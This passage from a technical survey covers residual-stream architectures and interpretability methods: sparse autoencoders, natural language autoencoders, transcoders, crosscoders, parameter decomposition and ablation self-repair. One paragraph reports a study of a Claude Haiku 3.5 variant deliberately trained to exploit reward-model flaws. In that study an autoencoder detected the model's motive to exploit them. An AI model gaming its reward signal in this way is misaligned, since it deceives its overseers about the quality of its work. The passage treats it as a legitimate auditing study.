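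The clearest example of a stream used for storage comes from *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian et al., 2026), which studies masked diffusion models. These models receive a text with some tokens hidden and predict all the hidden ones at once, using the context on both sides, whereas decoder-only models predict the next token.

In a model with about 337 million parameters, two streams lowered perplexity on the hidden tokens by 5.71% compared with a standard residual stream. A single stream with learned write strengths lowered it by 2.50%, so more than half of the gain depended on the second stream. A third or fourth stream lowered perplexity by only about another half a per cent.

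Alimaskina and colleagues edited the streams and found that one of them preserves what the early layers computed about each token. This stream stays fairly stable through the middle layers while the other accumulates evidence about the hidden tokens. The late layers then start reading from the stable stream again. The same stages appeared in a model with a billion parameters. Visible and hidden tokens also had different read weights. Giving every token the same average read weights made the predictions worse, but using one average for visible tokens and another for hidden ones removed 96% of that harm.

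This is good evidence that a network can learn to set information aside and return to it many layers later. The finding may not carry over to ordinary next-token language models, because every position in them has to both provide evidence and make a prediction. In a diffusion model, visible tokens provide the evidence and the predictions are made at the hidden ones.

### Attention over earlier layers

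Hyper-connections still add outputs together, only in several places. Attention Residuals, or AttnRes, keep every output separate. Each sublayer has a learned query vector $w_l$ and uses it to choose among the embedding and all earlier outputs at the same token:

$$u_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

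Four earlier vectors with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The query is the same for every token, but the outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too. The normalisation keeps long vectors from getting high scores just because they are long. Ordinary attention between tokens is unchanged.

Keeping every output requires a lot of communication in large training runs, because each one must be sent between groups of processors. The block version therefore divides the sublayers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and applies attention only to the block totals, the embedding and the running total of the current block. Using about eight blocks recovers most of the benefit. Across a range of model sizes, the block version reached the same loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

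The Kimi Team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without the block version. AttnRes scored higher on 14 of 15 tests and tied on the other:

| Test | Standard | Block AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 69.9 | 71.8 |
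| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The team notes that the gains are larger for multi-step reasoning than for knowledge, as one would expect if late layers were retrieving earlier results. But the biggest gain is on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so it amounts to about 15 more correct answers. The MMLU-Pro result doesn't fit the pattern very well, since that test also involves a lot of reasoning.

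Moonshot later used the method in its much larger Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports small but consistent improvements there, with about 4% overhead in training and 2% at inference. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version, with eight sublayers per block.

The learned weights roughly show what sublayers retrieve. In a model with 32 sublayers, each relied most on the output just before it, but the embedding kept a noticeable weight at all depths, especially before attention sublayers. A few late sublayers also drew on much earlier outputs. MLPs relied more on recent outputs than attention sublayers did. The embedding's continued weight agrees with evidence from ordinary transformers that information about the current token stays useful into late layers.

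Researchers have already proposed several variants. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reconsiders which vectors the model should attend over. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) splits the vector into parts and gives each part its own weights, so that one part can come mainly from layer 3 and another from layer 10. The Kimi Team had tried this with the block version, and the loss rose slightly, from 1.746 to 1.752. They took this to mean that a useful output is useful as a whole. That would be surprising if sublayers write many unrelated features at once, so the result is worth testing in larger models.

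González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat all these designs as memories that differ in how sublayers read and write. A standard stream and mHC have a fixed size, so new outputs have to share space with old ones. The memory in AttnRes grows with every sublayer. Their own design keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a matrix M as a second memory, where each output $v_i$ has a short key $k_i$. In its basic form, M minimises

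$$\sum_i\lVert v_i-Mk_i\rVert^2$$

so multiplying M by a key gives back roughly the output stored under it. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design had a lower perplexity than the standard design, mHC and AttnRes. The researchers also found that it was important to keep the matrix separate from the ordinary stream.

### Better retrieval or better gradients

AttnRes could help because sublayers retrieve more useful inputs, or because gradients spread more evenly across layers. In the 48-billion-parameter model, gradients were much more even across layers with AttnRes than without it.

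All the query vectors in AttnRes start at zero, so every earlier output initially gets the same weight. An equal average differs from a sum only in length, and each sublayer normalises its input. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation, a new AttnRes model therefore computes the same outputs as a standard transformer with the same weights, and the same gradients for those weights. Any advantage has to come from how the queries change during training.

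The Kimi Team compared several versions of a model with 436 million active parameters:

| How sublayers combine earlier outputs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard sum | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer, an earlier design with learned weights that are the same for every input | 1.767 |
| AttnRes over only the last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| AttnRes with learned weights that are the same for every input | 1.749 |
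| mHC | 1.747 |
| AttnRes in blocks of four sublayers | 1.746 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.737 |
| Full AttnRes with a query that depends on the token | 1.731 |

Full AttnRes lowers the loss by 0.029. Fixed weights, which are the same for every input, achieve 0.017 of that, and letting the weights depend on the content adds the remaining 0.012. The gain of 0.012 is good evidence for retrieval, since it comes from choosing different layers for different tokens. The gain of 0.017 is harder to interpret, because fixed weights can select useful layers but also change the gradients. It is also unclear why DenseFormer fails, since the paper gives essentially the same formula for it as for the fixed weights. The difference probably lies in details such as how the weights are scaled or initialised.

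No version in the table changes the gradients without also changing retrieval. That would be hard to do because $\alpha_{l,i}$ scales both an output and its gradient. One could let sublayers read distant outputs but block the gradient along those connections. But this would also stop early sublayers from learning to write information that later ones use, so a worse result could still come from either the changed gradients or less useful retrieval.

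Having gradients of similar size across layers may not explain much of the gain. The 48-billion-parameter model was trained with Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight matrix to a standard size, so even if the gradients in the first layers are three times larger than elsewhere, the steps there are hardly any larger. Gradients could still differ in direction or in how noisy they are.

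The version limited to the last eight outputs loses most of the direct gradient paths if the output layer has the same limit, because the gradient for the first sublayer then has to pass through at least three others. This version did no worse than the standard model, but hardly any better, which suggests that the benefit of AttnRes comes from access to distant layers.

The mHC results also suggest that better retrieval accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Without mixing, each stream passes gradients straight back as an ordinary residual stream does, and the model still gets nearly all of the improvement. However, the read and write weights change how much gradient each sublayer receives, so the existing experiments can't fully separate the effect of better retrieval from that of changed gradient flow.

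### What takes the place of the single vector

The bottleneck in a standard transformer, the row of residual vectors at each layer, gives interpretability researchers an obvious place to look. The newer designs have a bottleneck too, but it's larger:

| Design | What later layers can read at one token |
|---|---|
| Standard | One residual vector |
| mHC with four streams | Four vectors |
| Block AttnRes, 48-billion-parameter model | Up to 10 vectors |
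| Full AttnRes with 54 sublayers | Up to 55 vectors |

Most existing methods need only modest changes to work with mHC. The average of the four streams behaves much like an ordinary residual stream, because doubly stochastic mixing leaves it unchanged. Alimaskina and colleagues show that each sublayer adds its output to this average with a strength that varies by token. A lens could be applied to the average, but it would miss anything held in the differences between streams. If one stream has 3 in some slot and another has −3, their average is 0, yet a sublayer that reads them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 2.4.

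AttnRes is a bigger change. Each sublayer still takes one vector as input, but that vector limits only what that sublayer can read. If a researcher replaces the input at "Russia" with the one for "Japan" at layer 10, later layers can still read the embedding of "Russia" and everything the first nine layers wrote about it. To find where information passes to later tokens in an AttnRes model, as Zahedi and colleagues did in Gemma 3 4B, researchers would have to replace every stored vector at that token.

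The bottleneck argument also supports fewer conclusions about such a model. The stored vectors always include the embeddings, so together they carry the whole prompt even if the layers in between preserve none of it. A researcher therefore can't conclude that the lower layers preserved a piece of information just because a higher layer used it.

Still, separate outputs are easier to trace than a sum. In an ordinary residual stream, a researcher has to work out which sublayer wrote what, and later sublayers may have cancelled part of it. Full AttnRes keeps each output unchanged, and its weights show how much of it every later sublayer takes. Ordinary attention has a similar advantage over recurrent networks because it keeps separate keys and values for each earlier token, while recurrent networks compress all the earlier tokens into one state.

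These weights don't account for the length of the vectors, so a weight of 0.1 on an output of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on an output of length 4. A large contribution may also lie along directions that the sublayer ignores, so researchers would still have to change an output to find out whether the model uses it. In the block version, which is the practical one for large models, several outputs are added into each total, so part of the old problem remains.

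The best replacement for the residual vector depends on the question. Researchers can study a sublayer's input to find out what it responds to, and the sublayers' separate outputs, which exist in all of these designs and in the standard one, to find out where a piece of information came from. But to show that a model no longer has access to something, they have to check every vector that later layers can read. Methods that assume a single vector per layer can lead them to conclude wrongly that the information is gone, because a feature that has disappeared from one sublayer's input may come back several layers later.

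## Where to look for features

Probes and lenses can find only what researchers already have a label or a word for. To find other features, researchers train a second model to break something inside the first into simpler parts. They can break down a residual vector, the computation of one sublayer, the residual vectors of several layers together, or the weights. The choice affects what they can conclude about a feature's location, because one sublayer may compute the feature, the stream may hold it for many layers, and a different sublayer may read it.

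### The residual vector

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. For a residual vector h, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

with the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ kept at length one. The list z is much longer than h, but the second term pushes most of its entries to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, researchers train SAEs layer by layer on a model whose weights stay fixed. An SAE can therefore show what a vector contains at one layer, but not which sublayer put it there.

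The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its apparent meaning. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction.

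A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a residual vector in place of a word and writes a description of it, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the original vector accurately. In three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

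Each NLA covers one layer, and the choice of layer can change what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An NLA just below the middle of the network described the motive to exploit reward models. Another NLA, two-thirds of the way up, mentioned individual flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not reward models. An SAE at the lower layer also found only individual flaws.

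NLA descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. True claims recur across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones, so repetition is some evidence that a claim is right. But the model that writes the descriptions is a full language model and could infer things that the vector doesn't directly represent, so even an accurate description may go beyond what later sublayers can read from the vector.

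### A sublayer's computation

A transcoder imitates a sublayer, usually an MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})$$

Training again keeps most entries of z at zero. Each feature reads one direction and writes another, and belongs to a particular MLP. A transcoder can therefore suggest where the model computes something, which an SAE can't do.

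In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues describe a test that replaced every MLP's output in an 18-layer model with these predictions. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt only by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and adding correction terms.

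A cross-layer transcoder can also attribute a computation to the wrong layer. If layer 12 computes a result that was already predictable from the residual stream at layer 8, the transcoder can assign that result to layer 8.

### Several layers together

A crosscoder uses one list of features to reconstruct the residual vectors of many layers:

$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell}W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h^{\ell}+b\Big),\qquad \hat h^{\ell}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}z+b^{\ell}$$

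*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that an SAE's features belong to the layer it was trained on, so they can't show what several layers share. A crosscoder trained on several layers gives each feature a separate direction at every layer, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. The paper uses crosscoders to compare versions of a model saved during training.

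Crosscoders can also compare parallel residual streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* used the length of each feature's directions to identify the dominant stream, and found that a different stream was dominant from layer 4 onwards.

For ordinary residual streams, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes crosscoder features that were present in most layers but gradually changed direction. The crosscoder results don't show whether several layers built these features jointly or one layer created them and later layers amplified them.

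A crosscoder also gives each feature a single strength per token, shared across all layers, so the feature's relative strength at different layers is the same for every token. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a feature is active varies from token to token. A crosscoder can represent this only by learning several versions of the feature.

### The weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

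$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A separate network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token. Training removes the pieces predicted to be unnecessary in many combinations, including ones chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalises any change.

When the method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

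The separation between needed and unneeded pieces isn't clean, because some supposedly unneeded pieces evidently matter in combination. In a search for a damaging combination of these pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers note, however, that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable.

Parameter decomposition also covers attention, unlike transcoders of MLPs. In this model, several heads in one layer attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one pair of pieces that spans these heads, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, so the computation is not located in any single head.

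### Computed, held and read

In this invented example, the MLP at layer 8 detects that "dogs" is plural and adds 3d to the residual vector there, where d is a direction of length one. The component stays unchanged through layer 20. Attention at layer 16 copies it to "often", where the model needs it to choose a verb. At layer 21, the MLP reads the component at "dogs" and writes −3d, which erases it. If every method works perfectly, they find the following:

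| Method | What it finds |
|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each layer | The same feature 13 times, after layers 8 to 20 |
| Crosscoder | One feature, present after layers 8 to 20 |
| Transcoder for each MLP | A feature at layer 8 that writes d, and one at layer 21 that reads d and writes −d |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces at layer 8 that write d, and pieces at layers 16 and 21 that read it |

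The feature's location can mean where the model computes it (layer 8), where it holds it (layers 8 to 20), or where it reads it (layers 16 and 21). Someone who trains an SAE only at layer 20 will find the feature there but won't learn where the model computes or reads it.

A feature that persists across layers can look like a long chain of computations when it is represented in thirteen separate dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions an example in which cross-layer features replaced a seven-step chain with one step at the first layer.

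SAEs at different layers may not learn the same features. If each had an independent 90% chance of learning the plural as one clean feature, all 13 would do so only about a quarter of the time. At some layers, the feature might split into "plural animal" and "other plural". A gap in the sequence is therefore weak evidence that the model erased the feature and computed it again.

These distinctions also help explain why causal tracing and weight edits can point to different layers.

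### The objection to studying activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that methods such as SAEs find features of the activations, which may differ from the features that the model uses. Activations depend on the input, so they contain patterns from the data whether or not later layers respond to those patterns. For example, if all of a model's inputs lie on a complicated curve in two dimensions, an SAE may learn features for segments of the curve even if the model treats the two coordinates as unrelated.

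Their argument also applies when the model uses the information, because the SAE may divide it up differently from the model. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can encode each object with two active features, such as "red" and "square", or with one, such as "red square". Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the combined features.

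Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three features are active in each of two groups, listing them separately takes six active features, while listing every pair across the groups takes nine. But the sparsest description may not be the one that later layers use. The activations alone can't show which description those layers use, because that depends on the computation they perform.

In another of their examples, an MLP uses ten neurons to approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations. An SAE or a principal component analysis is unlikely to find that direction, because it doesn't stand out in the activations. A commenter who tried the example pointed out that gradients reveal the direction, since they depend on what the next layer reads.

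*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that a common way of scoring features doesn't separate trained models from untrained ones. The scores measure how well a written explanation matches the inputs on which a feature is active. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects what the model learned in training.

The comments on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post raise several objections:

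- **Researchers can test features by changing them.** If editing a feature has the expected effect on the output, the model probably uses something along that direction. The authors agree that this gives some evidence, but it may not distinguish the model's own feature from a similar direction.
- **A different division can still be informative.** Someone who finds "red square" has learned that the model represents both red and square. The authors reply that the vector's raw entries contain the same information too, and that working out how the model divides it is the whole purpose of the method.
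- **Weights don't explain themselves.** The same weights might be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another, so researchers also need to know what the activations refer to.
- **Transcoders and crosscoders have similar problems.** If a layer merely rotates the curve, both methods can still learn its segments as features. The authors agree about the basic versions of these methods.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat an SAE's features as the model's own without further tests, though the paper says it isn't conclusive. Activations are still a good place to look for what information the residual stream contains. To find out what the model reads from the stream, researchers also need the later weights, gradients or interventions.

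Parameter decomposition uses more of this information, and some evidence suggests that it avoids one of the problems. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the transcoders were splitting features to fill the available space, while parameter decomposition wasn't. But the comparison covers only one small model, and parameter decomposition also depends on data, since it uses the model's activations to predict which pieces matter.

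### Self-repair

Interventions can also mislead, because later components may compensate for what a researcher removes, an effect known as self-repair. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score for the right answer. When a researcher deletes it, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 3. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks much less important than it is.

Backup components are hard to find by removing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight backup heads that earlier research had identified in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup above a non-backup head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

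Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when part of a model is deleted, the component that compensates often follows the same rule as before, rather than detecting the damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

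Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activations gradually from the value for one statement to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much a later component r supported the right verdict, and described the result with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the signal is neutral, and −1 when it has the opposite answer's value. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3. The component then contributes −2 in the unedited model and 1 when the signal is neutral. An ordinary ablation would seem to show the component compensating with 3 units of support, but 2 of those units only cancel its earlier negative contribution.

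Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope and counteracted the signal, while the other 16 reinforced it. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate values that weren't used to fit them, but they hold only between the two natural values. The researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

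Normalisation may also cause self-repair. Removing a large vector can shorten the residual vector, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, this explained at most 4.5% of the compensation.

Backup heads can respond indirectly to the removal of another component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of Pythia-410M's information-retrieval heads one by one. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Removing only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the selected backup heads produced no backup response, so at least part of the response depends on a longer route through other components.

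Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a deleted one, can mislead researchers about where information is located. A component that computes a feature may appear unimportant when it is deleted. A backup may appear to hold the information in the normal model even if it contributes only after the deletion. To check for these errors, researchers can compare an ordinary ablation with one that keeps later components fixed at their usual outputs. They can also remove the component and its suspected backups together.

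Measuring each component's direct contribution to the output avoids deletion, but later erasure can make that method misleading as well.

### Testing a claim about location

Suppose someone finds the plural feature from the earlier example with an SAE and says that it lives at layer 20. Each sense of "stored" requires a different test:

| Sense | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | Change "dogs" to "dog" and see whether the vector after layer 20 changes | It does, but so do the vectors at all other layers |
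| Readable | Fit a decoder after layer 20 and try it on new prompts | It works, as would decoders after layers 8 to 19 |
| Persistent | Use the same decoder at other layers without refitting it | It works after layers 8 to 20 |
| Used | Replace the component along d with its value for "dog" and see whether the verb changes | It changes after layers 8 to 15, but not after layer 20 |

The test for carried information is so easy to pass that it can't support a claim about a particular layer. Even after layer 21 erases d, the vector almost surely still depends on the word. But the test can rule out some tokens, such as any that come before "dogs".

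To test readability, the decoder should beat a control with shuffled labels, and an SAE feature should reappear when the SAE is trained from different random starting points. Comparing the trained model with a randomly initialised one helps show whether the feature depends on learning. To test persistence, a crosscoder can follow a feature through many layers, but like the Jacobian lens, it doesn't show that the feature's direction stays the same.

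To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers should check necessity, sufficiency and specificity, as Barez and colleagues recommend for SAE features. Removing the feature should remove the behaviour it is supposed to cause, adding it should produce that behaviour, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. The edit should also work better than a random one of the same size. If removing the feature has no effect, researchers still need to check for self-repair and for copies of the feature in other directions or at other tokens.

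Even a successful edit can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching a direction can change the output as intended by activating a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a plural prompt gives the vector (1, 0) and a singular one gives (−1, 0). No later sublayer reads the first slot, but later sublayers would respond if the second slot, which is always 0, changed.

Patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the singular prompt into the plural one changes the plural prompt's vector to (0, −1). The second slot now changes the verb, although it didn't carry the subject's number in either prompt. Patching each slot separately reveals the problem, because neither patch changes the verb.

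In the layer-20 example, the test of use fails because attention has already copied the plural from "dogs" to "often" at layer 16. Removing it from "dogs" after layer 20 just leaves layer 21 with nothing to erase. The feature is readable and persistent at layer 20, but the choice of verb no longer depends on that copy. It is more accurate to say that layer 8 computes the plural at "dogs", attention at layer 16 copies it to "often", and the stream holds it at "dogs" through layer 20.
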